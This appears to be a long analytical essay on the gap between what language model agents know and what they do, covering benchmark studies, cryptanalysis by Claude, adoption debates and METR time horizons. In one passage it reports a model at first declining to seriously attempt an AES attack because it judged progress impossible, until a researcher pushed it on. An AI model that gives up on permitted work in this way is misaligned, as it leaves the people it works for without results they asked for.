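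Stock-outs do not measure the knowing-doing gap directly. Shelves were empty in about a quarter to a third of the weeks in which a model had correctly named a problem, and in 34 to 43 per cent of such weeks on the 15 seeds with long port congestion. But the last column shows that stock ran out less often when the models had missed the problem. Severe disruptions are easier to notice and also harder to withstand, and an empty shelf may result from an order placed weeks earlier. Stock-outs also leave out the opposite mistake of paying too much for protection. In one run, DeepSeek correctly diagnosed a canal closure that lasted two weeks. It then locked in freight rates for four weeks, flew units in, and ordered 80 more when 117 were already on the way and demand was about 20 a week. Its skill on that seed was −1.45.

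Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than the simple rule on nine seeds, and on each of them it spent more on air freight than the entire gap between its result and the rule's. About nine in ten of those air orders coincided with a real disruption, so it was overreacting to real events, not to noise. GPT-5.4 tended to do too little. On 87 per cent of the seeds with a price spike, it never locked in a freight rate, although its notes mentioned the spikes.

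Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly at control, not at working out the hidden state. That is plausible, but naming the right problem is a weak test of knowledge. A note that mentions the port counts as correct even if the model cannot estimate how long the congestion will last. The reference program has the exact probability that congestion will continue for another week, whereas the models get only a verbal description. The detection rate also does not count false alarms, so a model that reported all six conditions as problems every week would be credited with detecting every problem immediately.

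Their most detailed example of a failure to act could equally well be a failure to reason. The port was congested and the warehouse was empty, but Claude Sonnet 5 decided not to order because 104 units were already in transit. Those units were stuck behind the congestion it had diagnosed. If it believed they would arrive soon, ordering nothing was sensible. Its mistake resembles that of the student in Ryle's second regress, who accepts the premises but does not draw the conclusion. Drawing conclusions is part of intelligence even in the narrow sense. Comparing the model with a fair reference rules out missing information as the cause, but can't by itself separate poor inference from poor action. Telling them apart depends on how closely the researchers examine the model's beliefs.

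### Uncertainty and inconsistency

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, divide the cost of a bad decision into two parts. Let V(s, a) be the value of taking action a when the true state of the world is s, and let E stand for the average over the states the agent considers possible, weighted by its beliefs. The expected regret of an action is what the agent could expect to gain if it always knew the state before choosing:

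expected regret = E[max V(s, a′)] − E[V(s, a)]

Here a′ ranges over all the available actions. Adding and subtracting max E[V(s, a′)], the value of the best single action given the agent's uncertainty, splits this exactly into

belief-action gap = max E[V(s, a′)] − E[V(s, a)]

value of perfect information = E[max V(s, a′)] − max E[V(s, a′)]

For the commuter facing a 30 per cent chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected loss of 3, and always taking it has a loss of 2. Someone who knew the weather in advance would take it only on wet days, for an expected loss of 0.6. A commuter who leaves it at home therefore has an expected regret of 2.4. Of this, 1.0 is the belief-action gap, because taking the umbrella was the better choice given the commuter's own forecast. The remaining 1.4 is the value of perfect information, which the commuter could not have recovered without a better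 forecast.

The researchers applied this to gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter model, in a small maze. The model receives a nine-by-nine text map and has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. To estimate its beliefs, they trained probes, small classifiers that predict the model's position and the state of the key and door from its internal activity. To estimate its values, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the values that would best explain the observed moves. They did this once for moves the model had to make immediately and once for moves it made after reasoning, over 3,194 decisions.

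Without reasoning, the expected regret was 0.681, the sum of a belief-action gap of 0.467 and a value of perfect information of 0.214. With reasoning, the gap fell by 43 per cent to 0.268, but the value of perfect information rose to 0.314, so the expected regret fell by only about 15 per cent, to 0.582. Taken at face value, these figures mean that reasoning made the model act much more consistently with its beliefs but made those beliefs vaguer.

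In states the probe had not seen in training, it named the model's exact cell 35 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13 per cent after. This drop may not mean that the model became less certain of its position, which would be odd because the whole map is visible to it. The probe reads the last three tokens (words or parts of words) of the prompt in the first case and of the reasoning in the second, and the end of a chain of reasoning may carry less information about position.

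The inferred values are even less reliable. They predicted 29 per cent of the model's moves in unfamiliar states before reasoning and 45 per cent after, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four directions. Because the researchers infer the values from the model's moves and then judge the moves by those values, a better fit could by itself make the moves look more consistent. The decomposition is exact whatever the beliefs and values are. The method is more useful than these numbers, which come from one model in one maze, and someone could apply it to a task like the importer's.

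### Knowing when to ask for help

Tools offer a simpler comparison, because researchers can ask a model whether it needs one before letting it use any. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, gave 18 models 1,076 tasks. In one condition, the model could only list the tools a task required. In another, it did the task, and the researchers recorded which tools it used. If a user asks for the capital of France and today's weather there, the model should recall the capital and look up only the weather.

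When every part of a task required a tool, the instruction-following version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B listed the right tools but did not use them correctly in 44 per cent of cases. The reverse happened in about 1 per cent, leaving a net gap of 42.58 percentage points. In the version trained to reason before answering, the net gap was 1.96 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's gap fell from 10.00 points to 3.87 when the model could reason first. But DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, had a gap of 44.51 points.

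However, in 74 per cent of tasks that mixed both kinds of question, GPT-5, a reasoning model, listed the right tools but used the wrong set. When a task needed no tools, reasoning increased Claude Sonnet 4.5's net gap from 8.55 to 33.67 points. The model often recognised that it needed no tool but called one anyway.

A net gap near zero can also be misleading, because opposite errors cancel out. GPT-4o had a gap of exactly zero on the mixed tasks only because the cases where it was right about just one thing were split evenly between the two. It was wrong about both in 89 per cent of those tasks.

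Calling an unnecessary tool is a rather mild failure to act on knowledge. Qwen3-Max solved 96 per cent of the tasks that needed no tools, though it usually used them anyway. People also check facts they are fairly sure of. The needless calls waste time and money, but a failure is more telling when the model needs a tool and indicates this in its output, yet doesn't use the tool properly. In such cases, reasoning removed most of the gap between indicating the need and acting on it in several model families.

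*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested whether models act on knowledge of their own weaknesses. The study measured the accuracy of 16 models in eight subject areas and called an area weak for a model if it scored below its own median there. The models then did tasks that combined two areas. On each part, a model could answer by itself, use a tool or ask for human review. Wang counted a wrong answer as a confident failure if the model had answered by itself in a weak area.

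When the models had no special information, they failed confidently on 60.0 per cent of the parts in their weak areas. Adding the model's own scores to the prompt did not help (60.5 per cent). Telling the model to take the scores into account reduced the rate to 51.4 per cent. The rate fell to 14.3 per cent when an outside program made the decision and diverted those parts.

Wang interprets the results to mean that models know their limits to some extent but lack control. The lack of improvement from the scores alone supports this less than it seems to, because a model that learns it is right 40 per cent of the time still has to know how bad a wrong answer is compared with a referral, just as the commuter needed to know how bad getting wet would be. The instruction supplied some of that information, and failures fell. The 51.4 per cent that remained when the models had both the scores and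 the instruction is more striking.

The 14.3 per cent figure is weak evidence about the models, because the program made the decision for them, and a referral does not count as a failure even if the helper gets the answer wrong. The fallible helper that Wang tested got about half of 540 referred parts right, and at that accuracy overall success rose only from 37 to 48 per cent. Twenty human volunteers had no confident failures, but they had scored close to the maximum on the preliminary questions, so they had few weaknesses to act on. The study's measure of miscalibration did not help to predict which models would fail confidently once Wang had allowed for their accuracy.

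### Do knowledge and acting skill rise together?

These experiments compare what one model believes with what it does. Another way to test whether knowing and acting are separate is to compare many models and see whether those that do best on exams are also the best agents. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not just how many abilities someone has. Charles Spearman, who introduced the idea, noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers can look for the same pattern in AI by treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests.

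The usual method is to look for a weighted sum of the scores that accounts for as much of the variation among models as possible. This is the first principal component. A further component does the same for the variation that is left over, and so on, until what remains is no larger than one would expect from random data. (Factor analysis is a close relative that tries to separate what the tests share from what is peculiar to each.)

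How much of the variation in models' scores the largest dimension explains depends heavily on the tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor explained 75 per cent of the variation, and the data did not support a second. *CogBattery* (2026) used cognitive tasks of the kind psychologists give to people, and the first component explained only 39 per cent. That analysis kept two dimensions, although a version with fewer measures kept one. Scores on two working-memory measures correlated at 0.32 in people but 0.08 in models, so abilities that are correlated in people need not be correlated in models.

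For agentic tasks, the most relevant analysis is *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. The analysis's first component explained about half the variation in benchmark scores and gave positive weight to tests of science, mathematics and programming. Another component, of borderline statistical significance, gave high positive weights to benchmarks in which a model does office work in a simulated company, operates a computer or plays the factory-building game *Factorio*. It gave negative weights to two tests of visual understanding and to a set of extremely hard mathematics problems.

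The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, which is why it is called "Claudiness". A model with a low score is worse at these tasks than its general level would suggest, but it may still be a good agent. The two components don't correspond to knowledge and action, because the general one includes SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix faults in real software, and Balrog, in which they play games. Acting skill mostly rose together with everything else, and the remaining variation separated it from vision and hard mathematics more than from knowledge in general.

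Even a large general component need not mean that one ability lies behind every score. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and the figure was nearly as high for benchmarks of different kinds (0.68) as for those of the same kind (0.79). But newer models have usually had more computing power and more training of every sort. If release date accounts for three-quarters of the variation in each of two scores, and the remaining variation is unrelated, the scores will still correlate at 0.75. Such a correlation could arise even if developers did entirely separate work on each skill every year.

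Epoch AI calls this possibility the "contingent" world, as opposed to a "deep" world in which a single underlying ability improves everything. It regards the Claude component as modest evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic programming and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. A contingent world would support the learning claim, since developers would have to train acting skill separately. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from one borderline component in data with many gaps, which the analyst filled with estimates from similar models.

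*APTBench* (2025) found that general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming poorly predicted how well models performed as agents working at a computer terminal or serving customers. Part of the reason is that most leading models had similar scores on the general tests, while their scores on the terminal test ranged from about 15 to over 40. Such similar general scores could not predict those differences well, even if knowledge and acting skill were closely related. It also found that a few models did well on every type of agent test, as one would expect if acting skill carried over from one task to another.

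The structure researchers find also varies with the models and benchmarks they choose. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one early study found three factors in language models (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), whereas another found only one. It attributes such conflicts partly to test sets that are too narrow. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which analysed 60 models on 44 benchmarks, found that models with similar rankings in a popular contest judged by users could have quite different strengths. Individual models can differ greatly even if there is a general factor, just as some people are tall and thin even though height and weight are correlated.

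### Competing explanations of the gap

The simplest explanation is poor elicitation, meaning that the model has the skill but the prompt or the software around it does not bring it out. The button game supports this explanation well. When Schmied and colleagues made the models press every button once at the start, Gemma2 27B came close to matching the UCB rule without any new training. It could evidently choose well after it had been made to explore. But deciding to explore is a large part of acting well in an unfamiliar situation, and the model lacked that part of the skill.

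The reasoning versions of models are more ambiguous evidence because developers have usually given them further reinforcement learning as well as more room to think. If the gap closes after extra training, that is roughly what the learning claim predicts. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had the same gap in mind in *PaperGuide*, where they trained small models to draft a plan for searching scientific papers and then follow it. After training, a 3-billion-parameter model rivaled models ten times its size on a measure that combines accuracy with the number of steps. However, as in the button game, they measured performance and not the gap itself.

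The belief a model writes down may also not be the one that guides its action. A model might write the correct diagnosis because text of that kind usually contains one, while something else determines its choice. Okcu and colleagues looked for this by interrupting the model's reasoning at many points and forcing it to move. Its preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. When the model stated a decision in its reasoning, its preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. For a smaller set of 46 decisions, they also questioned the model about the map during its reasoning. Of the 682 changes of preferred move they examined in that set, only 14 coincided with any answer changing from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

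Yet the written reasoning did affect the model's choice of move. When the researchers paired the map from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the model assigned a probability of about 0.6 to 0.67 to the move that matched the reasoning and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that matched the map. Adding one sentence saying that the second-best move was correct usually changed its choice. This makes it hard to argue that the text and the action are unrelated, at least in this model.

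Probes examine a model's internal activity, so they don't rely on the text it writes. Deb and Krishnan describe work by Cheng and colleagues, who could read from this activity both whether a model took a tool to be necessary and whether it would call one, and found that the two signals diverged in the later layers of the network. According to the same review, Sobotka and colleagues found that models playing strategic games had internal beliefs about the opponent that were often accurate but only weakly connected to the chosen move. If so, insincere text can't fully explain why models fail to act on what they seem to know. But a successful probe shows only that information is present, and a belief that the network never uses probably shouldn't count as something the model knows.

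The remaining possibility is that acting is a separate ability that these models have less of. The supply task comes closest to showing this, because four models with similar detection rates had very different results. But the failures look too varied to come from a shortage of one ability. Gemma2 explored too little, DeepSeek overspent on a short disruption, GPT-5.4 didn't use helpful options, and Claude called tools it had said it didn't need. Smith and colleagues came to a similar view of their brain-damaged patients, who could fail at one everyday task and manage another. If a single ability were missing, a model that learned to manage the importer's stock should also become more willing to press an untried button and better at avoiding unnecessary tools.

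## Whether acting has larger effects than knowing

In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that agency is "significantly more powerful and significantly more scarce" than intelligence, and said he had been wrong about this for decades. He was writing about people. *High Agency Matters* (Osmani, 2025) quotes him in career advice to engineers, where agency means initiative, such as fixing a problem without waiting for instructions. Agency in this sense is broader than skill at acting, which someone can have while pursuing goals that others set.

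The evidence on people is mixed. Osmani cites the psychologist Angela Duckworth's studies of spelling-bee contestants and of cadets at West Point, the US military academy, in which grit (perseverance and passion for long-term goals) was a better predictor than IQ of who got through. Osmani also cites research that found promotions and pay rises to be more strongly linked to a proactive personality than to intelligence. But in data on more than 11,000 cadets that Duckworth and colleagues published in 2019, grit and physical fitness predicted who would finish the initial training better than cognitive ability did, while cognitive ability was the best predictor of academic and military grades. Marcus Credé and colleagues combined 88 samples in 2017 and found that grit had a correlation of only about 0.18 with performance and was hard to tell apart from conscientiousness.

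Selection can also make intelligence look less important than it is. West Point admits people partly on their test scores, so its cadets differ less in intelligence than the public does. If intelligence correlated at 0.5 with success in the whole population, the correlation would fall to about 0.28 among people whose scores vary half as much, even though an extra point of intelligence would help each of them just as much.

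Agency could seem more powerful than knowledge simply because it is scarcer. Suppose that what people achieve is their knowledge multiplied by their agency. Someone with nine units of knowledge and one of agency achieves 9. Another unit of agency would raise this to 18, but another unit of knowledge would raise it only to 10. For someone with one unit of knowledge and nine of agency, another unit of knowledge would have the larger effect. Osmani's comparison of agency to an engine and intelligence to its fuel fits this model better than the idea that one is more powerful than the other.

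### The argument and its arithmetic

The impact claim about AI therefore needs an argument of its own. It usually goes something like this:

1. Advice changes the world only when someone acts on it.
2. People have limited time to read advice and carry it out.
3. A system that acts by itself removes that limit, and its owners can copy it.
4. So a gain in acting skill changes more than an equal gain in knowledge.

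A formula that the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out for parallel processors in the 1960s shows how much the human part of a job can matter. If AI takes over a share p of the work and does it s times faster, while people do the rest at their old speed, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If AI does 90 per cent of a job 100 times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job takes 0.1 + 0.009 of the original time, which makes it about 9 times faster. If AI does the entire job at that speed, the job is 100 times faster.

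| Share of the job that AI does | AI works 10 times faster | AI works 100 times faster | AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

Copying an AI makes the last human step even more important. If each job still needs a tenth of the human time it once did, the same workforce can finish at most ten times as many jobs, however many copies are running. If the jobs need no human time, the limit depends on computing power and other resources instead.

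This is a strong argument for automating whole jobs, but the formula has no term for acting. The remaining tenth of a job might be a judgement that the AI doesn't know enough to make, and more knowledge would then remove the bottleneck. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan divides software work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering it, which includes understanding it well enough to be accountable for it. Coding agents speed up the second part, which he puts at perhaps a third of the total, so even instant coding would make the whole job only 1.5 times faster. He thinks the other two parts may be growing as coding gets quicker. If they took 20 per cent longer, the whole job would be only 1.25 times faster, and if they took 50 per cent longer, it would be no faster at all.

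In this example, the part that looks most like carrying out a plan is no longer the bottleneck. Some of the remaining work, such as planning and testing, also requires skill at acting, and better agents may take it over. Accountability is different, because people may be unwilling to let an agent take responsibility for a software release even if it is very good at releasing software.

Other delays have nothing to do with human attention. Narayanan notes that clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years and require thousands of people. An AI system that ran a trial without help would still have to wait to see whether the patients got better. Step 2 of the argument therefore leaves out a limit that skill at acting can't remove, though better knowledge might reduce it by showing which treatments aren't worth testing.

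### Answers that people were waiting for

Step 1 is close to a truism, but sometimes the action is so easy that the knowledge makes nearly all the difference. HAWK, for example, was a proposed method for producing digital signatures that even a quantum computer should not be able to forge. Its international design team included researchers at Leiden, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). It had survived two years of expert review in a competition to choose new standards for NIST, the US standards agency.

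Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The expected number of operations needed to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as large to regain its intended security, which would have removed much of its appeal.

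HAWK hides its key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Straznickas and Weis (2026), of Anthropic, explain that the attack uses a symmetry of this grid. For a version of size n, it reduces the problem to finding the shortest distances between points in grids of n/2 + 1 dimensions, or 129 dimensions for the smallest version. The difficulty of that search grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so reducing them helps a lot. Mathematicians had already proved that such a symmetry would make an attack possible, but not that anyone could find one efficiently.

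Anthropic researchers posted the attack to a public mailing list on 28 July 2026. According to a newsletter by the security firm Qtonic Quantum (2026), a cryptographer confirmed it within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the post. Anthropic had sent the designers the attack in June, so they had more than those 17 hours to consider it.

The discovery had a limited immediate effect because nobody had deployed HAWK. But it ended the candidacy of a scheme that might have become a standard, and this required only a message and a reply. Letting the model withdraw HAWK on its own would have added almost nothing.

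Producing the knowledge, however, took a good deal of acting skill. Several copies of the model worked together in a closed environment, with programming tools and published papers. One copy dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but another pursued it and made it work. The copies then wrote software to check the result. A person who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography gave occasional advice, mostly about project management. HAWK is therefore a good counterexample to the idea that AI must act on the outside world to have a large effect, but not to the idea that acting skill matters, because the copies needed that skill to make the discovery.

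Anthropic's other main result shows the value of persistence more clearly. It concerns a weakened form of AES, a widely used encryption method, with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. At first the model would not seriously attempt an attack, because it considered any improvement impossible. A researcher told it to look for something new, and later sent three more messages over about a day. These told it to stop looking for easy attacks and not to switch to another cipher, but gave no technical help. Three days later the model found the idea behind an attack 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, though still far too slow to use.

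In a few sentences, the researcher had supplied something close to what Karpathy meant by agency, and this seems to have made a great difference. It suggests that agency was what the model lacked, but this is only one case, and nobody knows whether the model would eventually have found the attack without the messages.

The outside commentary *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) calls the two results "very different in quality". They also differ in how easily people can check them. Anyone can run the attack on HAWK and see whether it recovers a key, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the attack on AES, which the model had found in a week. If finding an attack takes one week and checking it takes four, finding it instantly would make the whole process only 1.25 times as fast.

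Predicting the structures of proteins has had a larger effect than either attack. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold, which is hardly an agent, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. In 2022 DeepMind released predictions for about 200 million proteins, roughly a thousand times as many as laboratories had worked out. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

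AlphaFold's effect can be credited at least partly to knowing, even though it learned from biologists' laboratory work and others had to turn its predictions into experiments or drugs. Many of the biologists who used the predictions would have been at work anyway, and the predictions changed what they could achieve. An equally skilled robot that worked out structures one at a time would have needed a very long time to match AlphaFold's database.

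AlphaFold also shows that step 3 favours acting less than it seems to, because knowledge can be copied too, usually with less computing power. Every laboratory can use a prediction that DeepMind computed once, whereas an agent uses more computing power each time it does a job. Copying agents is most valuable when someone has to repeat the work for each customer, as with moving websites, and less valuable when a single discovery can serve everyone.

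### Power, adoption and liability

Step 3 also assumes that people will let a capable system act. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to transform society as electricity and the internet did, but reject the view that it is a separate, highly autonomous species. In a passage quoted in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they argue that the important question about AI's effects concerns power, "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than intelligence.

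This sounds like the impact claim, but they draw a different conclusion from it. They hold that people owe their power more to knowledge and tools than to biology, and that AI is one more tool. On a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Kapoor adds that even capable systems can have power in the real world only if people and institutions make choices that allow it. On this view, a more skilful agent gains power only when people give it something to control, so what they let it control matters as much as its skill.

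Narayanan distinguishes four stages between an advance in AI and its full effect. Developers improve the models, companies build products from them, people learn to use the products, and organisations then rearrange their work. When factory owners first replaced steam engines with electric generators, they gained little. It took about 40 years to develop factories that used electricity's main advantage, its ability to deliver power wherever it was needed. Narayanan expects organisations to take decades to rearrange their work around AI, and says this has barely begun even in software.

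Liability can slow adoption further. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that doctors face malpractice claims, professional codes and rules about medical devices. A hospital may therefore require a doctor to approve every treatment even if an AI system could manage without one. In the formula, the law can keep p at 90 per cent when the technology would allow 100. These limits apply mainly to people who obey the law, so they would do little to slow a thief who uses an agent to break into servers.

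Unreliability is another obstacle, but it is a different kind of objection because reliability is part of acting skill. An agent that succeeds 70 per cent of the time might always succeed at the same tasks, and its owner could then hand those over completely. Or it might have a 30 per cent chance of failing at any task, and someone would have to check everything. Narayanan's team found that accuracy rose sharply over about two years of model releases, while reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. If unreliability is what holds adoption back, a gain in acting skill could have a very large effect, much as the impact claim predicts.

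The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, replies that the most aggressive adopters will determine how quickly change happens. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospitals' involvement. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12 per cent of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The figures don't directly conflict, because the questions were different. Both are for doctors who take advice from chatbots. This use can spread quickly because the doctor remains responsible for the decision, so it is weak evidence of how soon hospitals will allow AI systems to treat patients.

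The group's better reply is that AI need not spread widely to have large effects. The group emphasises adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and can use their newest models immediately to speed up their own research. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds that competition encourages adoption, because people who use agents will outcompete those who use only tools. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that competition matters but doubt that it always produces anything useful. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write more documents, for example, they may do much more work and reach the same result.

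Narayanan and Kapoor think these barriers would remain even if AI systems improved themselves, because a better design does not shorten a clinical trial or change a law. But they concede that such self-improvement would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. In July 2026 Narayanan still defended the framework, but said it applies "unless and until" there is a discontinuity of this kind. An essay of theirs from August is titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". Narayanan also said in July that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries. In September, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. That is strong evidence against Narayanan's view of AI's creativity, but it hardly affects the argument about adoption, since a proof needs no licence and exposes nobody to a malpractice claim.

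Everyday life offers them some support. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) wrote in September that AI was still "a rounding error" in everyday life, even though Lambert considers the technology revolutionary. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) wrote in November that people were adopting generative AI in an entirely ordinary way. Neither observation shows how quickly an AI company or an army can change.

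theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, maintains that the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI can do everything a person can do, but better. That is the bottom row of the table, where no human step remains. The question is certainly important, but it leaves out permission. An AI system could be able to do an entire job while the law still required a person to do part of it.

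People may also get large effects from AI without handing over whole jobs. The essay *possible principles of superagency* predicts that "superagentic" actors, who achieve goals far more efficiently and reliably than any single person, will arrive before superintelligent ones. It also predicts that the first will be people working with AI systems, because people still have some qualities that agency requires and AI lacks. If so, the earliest large gains may go to people who already know what they want to do and need help doing it.

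### Gains without a common unit

Step 4 compares "equal" gains in knowledge and acting skill, but the two have no common unit. Ten points on a science exam and ten points on a test of computer use are only numerically equal. One could instead compare gains by how unusual they are, but this depends on the group, since a gain that is unusual among people may be ordinary among language models.

The AI Futures Project defends rough comparisons of intelligence by pointing out that a jumbo jet is obviously larger than a person, even though size has several dimensions. This is a fair reply to the claim that intelligence can never be compared. But the impact claim compares gains in two different things, which is more like comparing a jet's size with its loudness.

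The choice of unit can reverse the answer. In the earlier example, where achievement was knowledge multiplied by agency, one more unit of agency had a much larger effect than one more unit of knowledge. But the extra unit doubled agency, while it raised knowledge by only 11 per cent. A 10 per cent rise in either has the same effect. More generally, achievement might depend on K^a × A^b, where K is knowledge, A is agency, and a and b measure how much each contributes. For small percentage gains, the impact claim would then mean that b is larger than a. To test this, researchers would need scales on which "10 per cent more knowledge" has a clear meaning, which exam scores don't provide.

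Money is a more practical unit. An AI company can ask whether another million dollars would achieve more if spent on its models' knowledge or on their ability to act. The answer would be useful to the company but would depend on current prices and on what its models could already do. The same training may also improve both. If AI systems learn through action, as Chai and Railton argue, a company that pays for practice at acting also gets some knowledge, and it may be impossible to tell which produced the effect.

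A weaker form of the claim avoids the problem by holding knowledge fixed. We can take a system that gives good advice and ask how much more would change if it could also carry out that advice competently. For HAWK, almost nothing more would have changed, because skilled people were ready to act as soon as they had the result. Much more would change for a company with one engineer and a thousand websites to move, because the engineer may already know how to move a website and lack only the time. A better plan might save a few minutes per website, whereas an agent that could be trusted with the whole job would save nearly all the work.

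The claim that acting has larger effects than knowing therefore holds only under some conditions. Gains in acting skill change more than further knowledge does when good answers are already plentiful, people have too little time to carry them out, and the law allows a machine to do so. Chatbots have made the first condition more common by making advice easy to get. If agents make advice easy to carry out as well, the next bottleneck may be permission, the time an experiment takes, or an answer that nobody has yet.

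## What the distinction does to forecasts of AI's impact

An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish a 100-step task only about 37 per cent of the time, because 0.99^100 is about 0.37. At 99.9 per cent a step, it will finish about 90 per cent of the time. On an exam that tested the same steps one by one, its score would rise by less than one percentage point. Someone who forecasts AI's impact from exam scores would therefore conclude that little had changed, even though the agent would finish more than twice as many tasks.

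| Reliability per step | Finishes 10 steps | Finishes 100 steps | Finishes 1,000 steps | Length it finishes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically never | 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

The table assumes that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the task. Agents that check their own work can do much better. Suppose an agent is right 99 per cent of the time on each step but notices and repairs nine of every ten mistakes. Only one step in a thousand then stays wrong, so the agent finishes 100 steps 90 per cent of the time without knowing anything more about the steps. This works only where mistakes are visible and the agent can undo them.

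Errors can also cluster in particular tasks. A model that always fails at a tenth of its tasks and never at the rest will finish 90 per cent, however long the tasks are, and taking more care over each step won't help. Researchers therefore need to measure how far the arithmetic applies to real agents.

### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

The best-known measure of acting skill is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Against the METR graph*, a critical article in Transformer, quotes the AI Futures Project as calling the time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

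METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals first attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. It then runs an AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve that can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

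Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. This horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent success and 25 minutes at 80 per cent (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These figures imply a β of about 0.8. If GPT-5 had the same risk of a fatal error in each minute's worth of work, its 80 per cent horizon would have been 44 minutes, and it would have succeeded at 18-hour tasks only 0.4 per cent of the time, whereas the fitted curve gives 16 per cent.

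GPT-5 therefore did worse on short tasks and better on long ones than it would have if its errors were independent. Self-correction may be part of the reason, but METR's data also show that failures cluster on particular tasks. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a model fails a task every time, it probably lacks something the task requires, possibly a piece of knowledge.

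The horizon has grown quickly. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the estimate for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the start of 2026, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and after only a month the researcher's own forecasts seemed much too conservative.

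By May the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a work week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months. Going from five hours to 40 takes three doublings, or about 11 months at that rate.

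### How much the horizon can bear

Statistical critics have cast more doubt on METR's individual time horizons than on the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's more skilled testers did the harder tasks, a possible bias that has not been tested.

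Doublings of the time horizon also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive than it looked, and the growth since GPT-5 more impressive.

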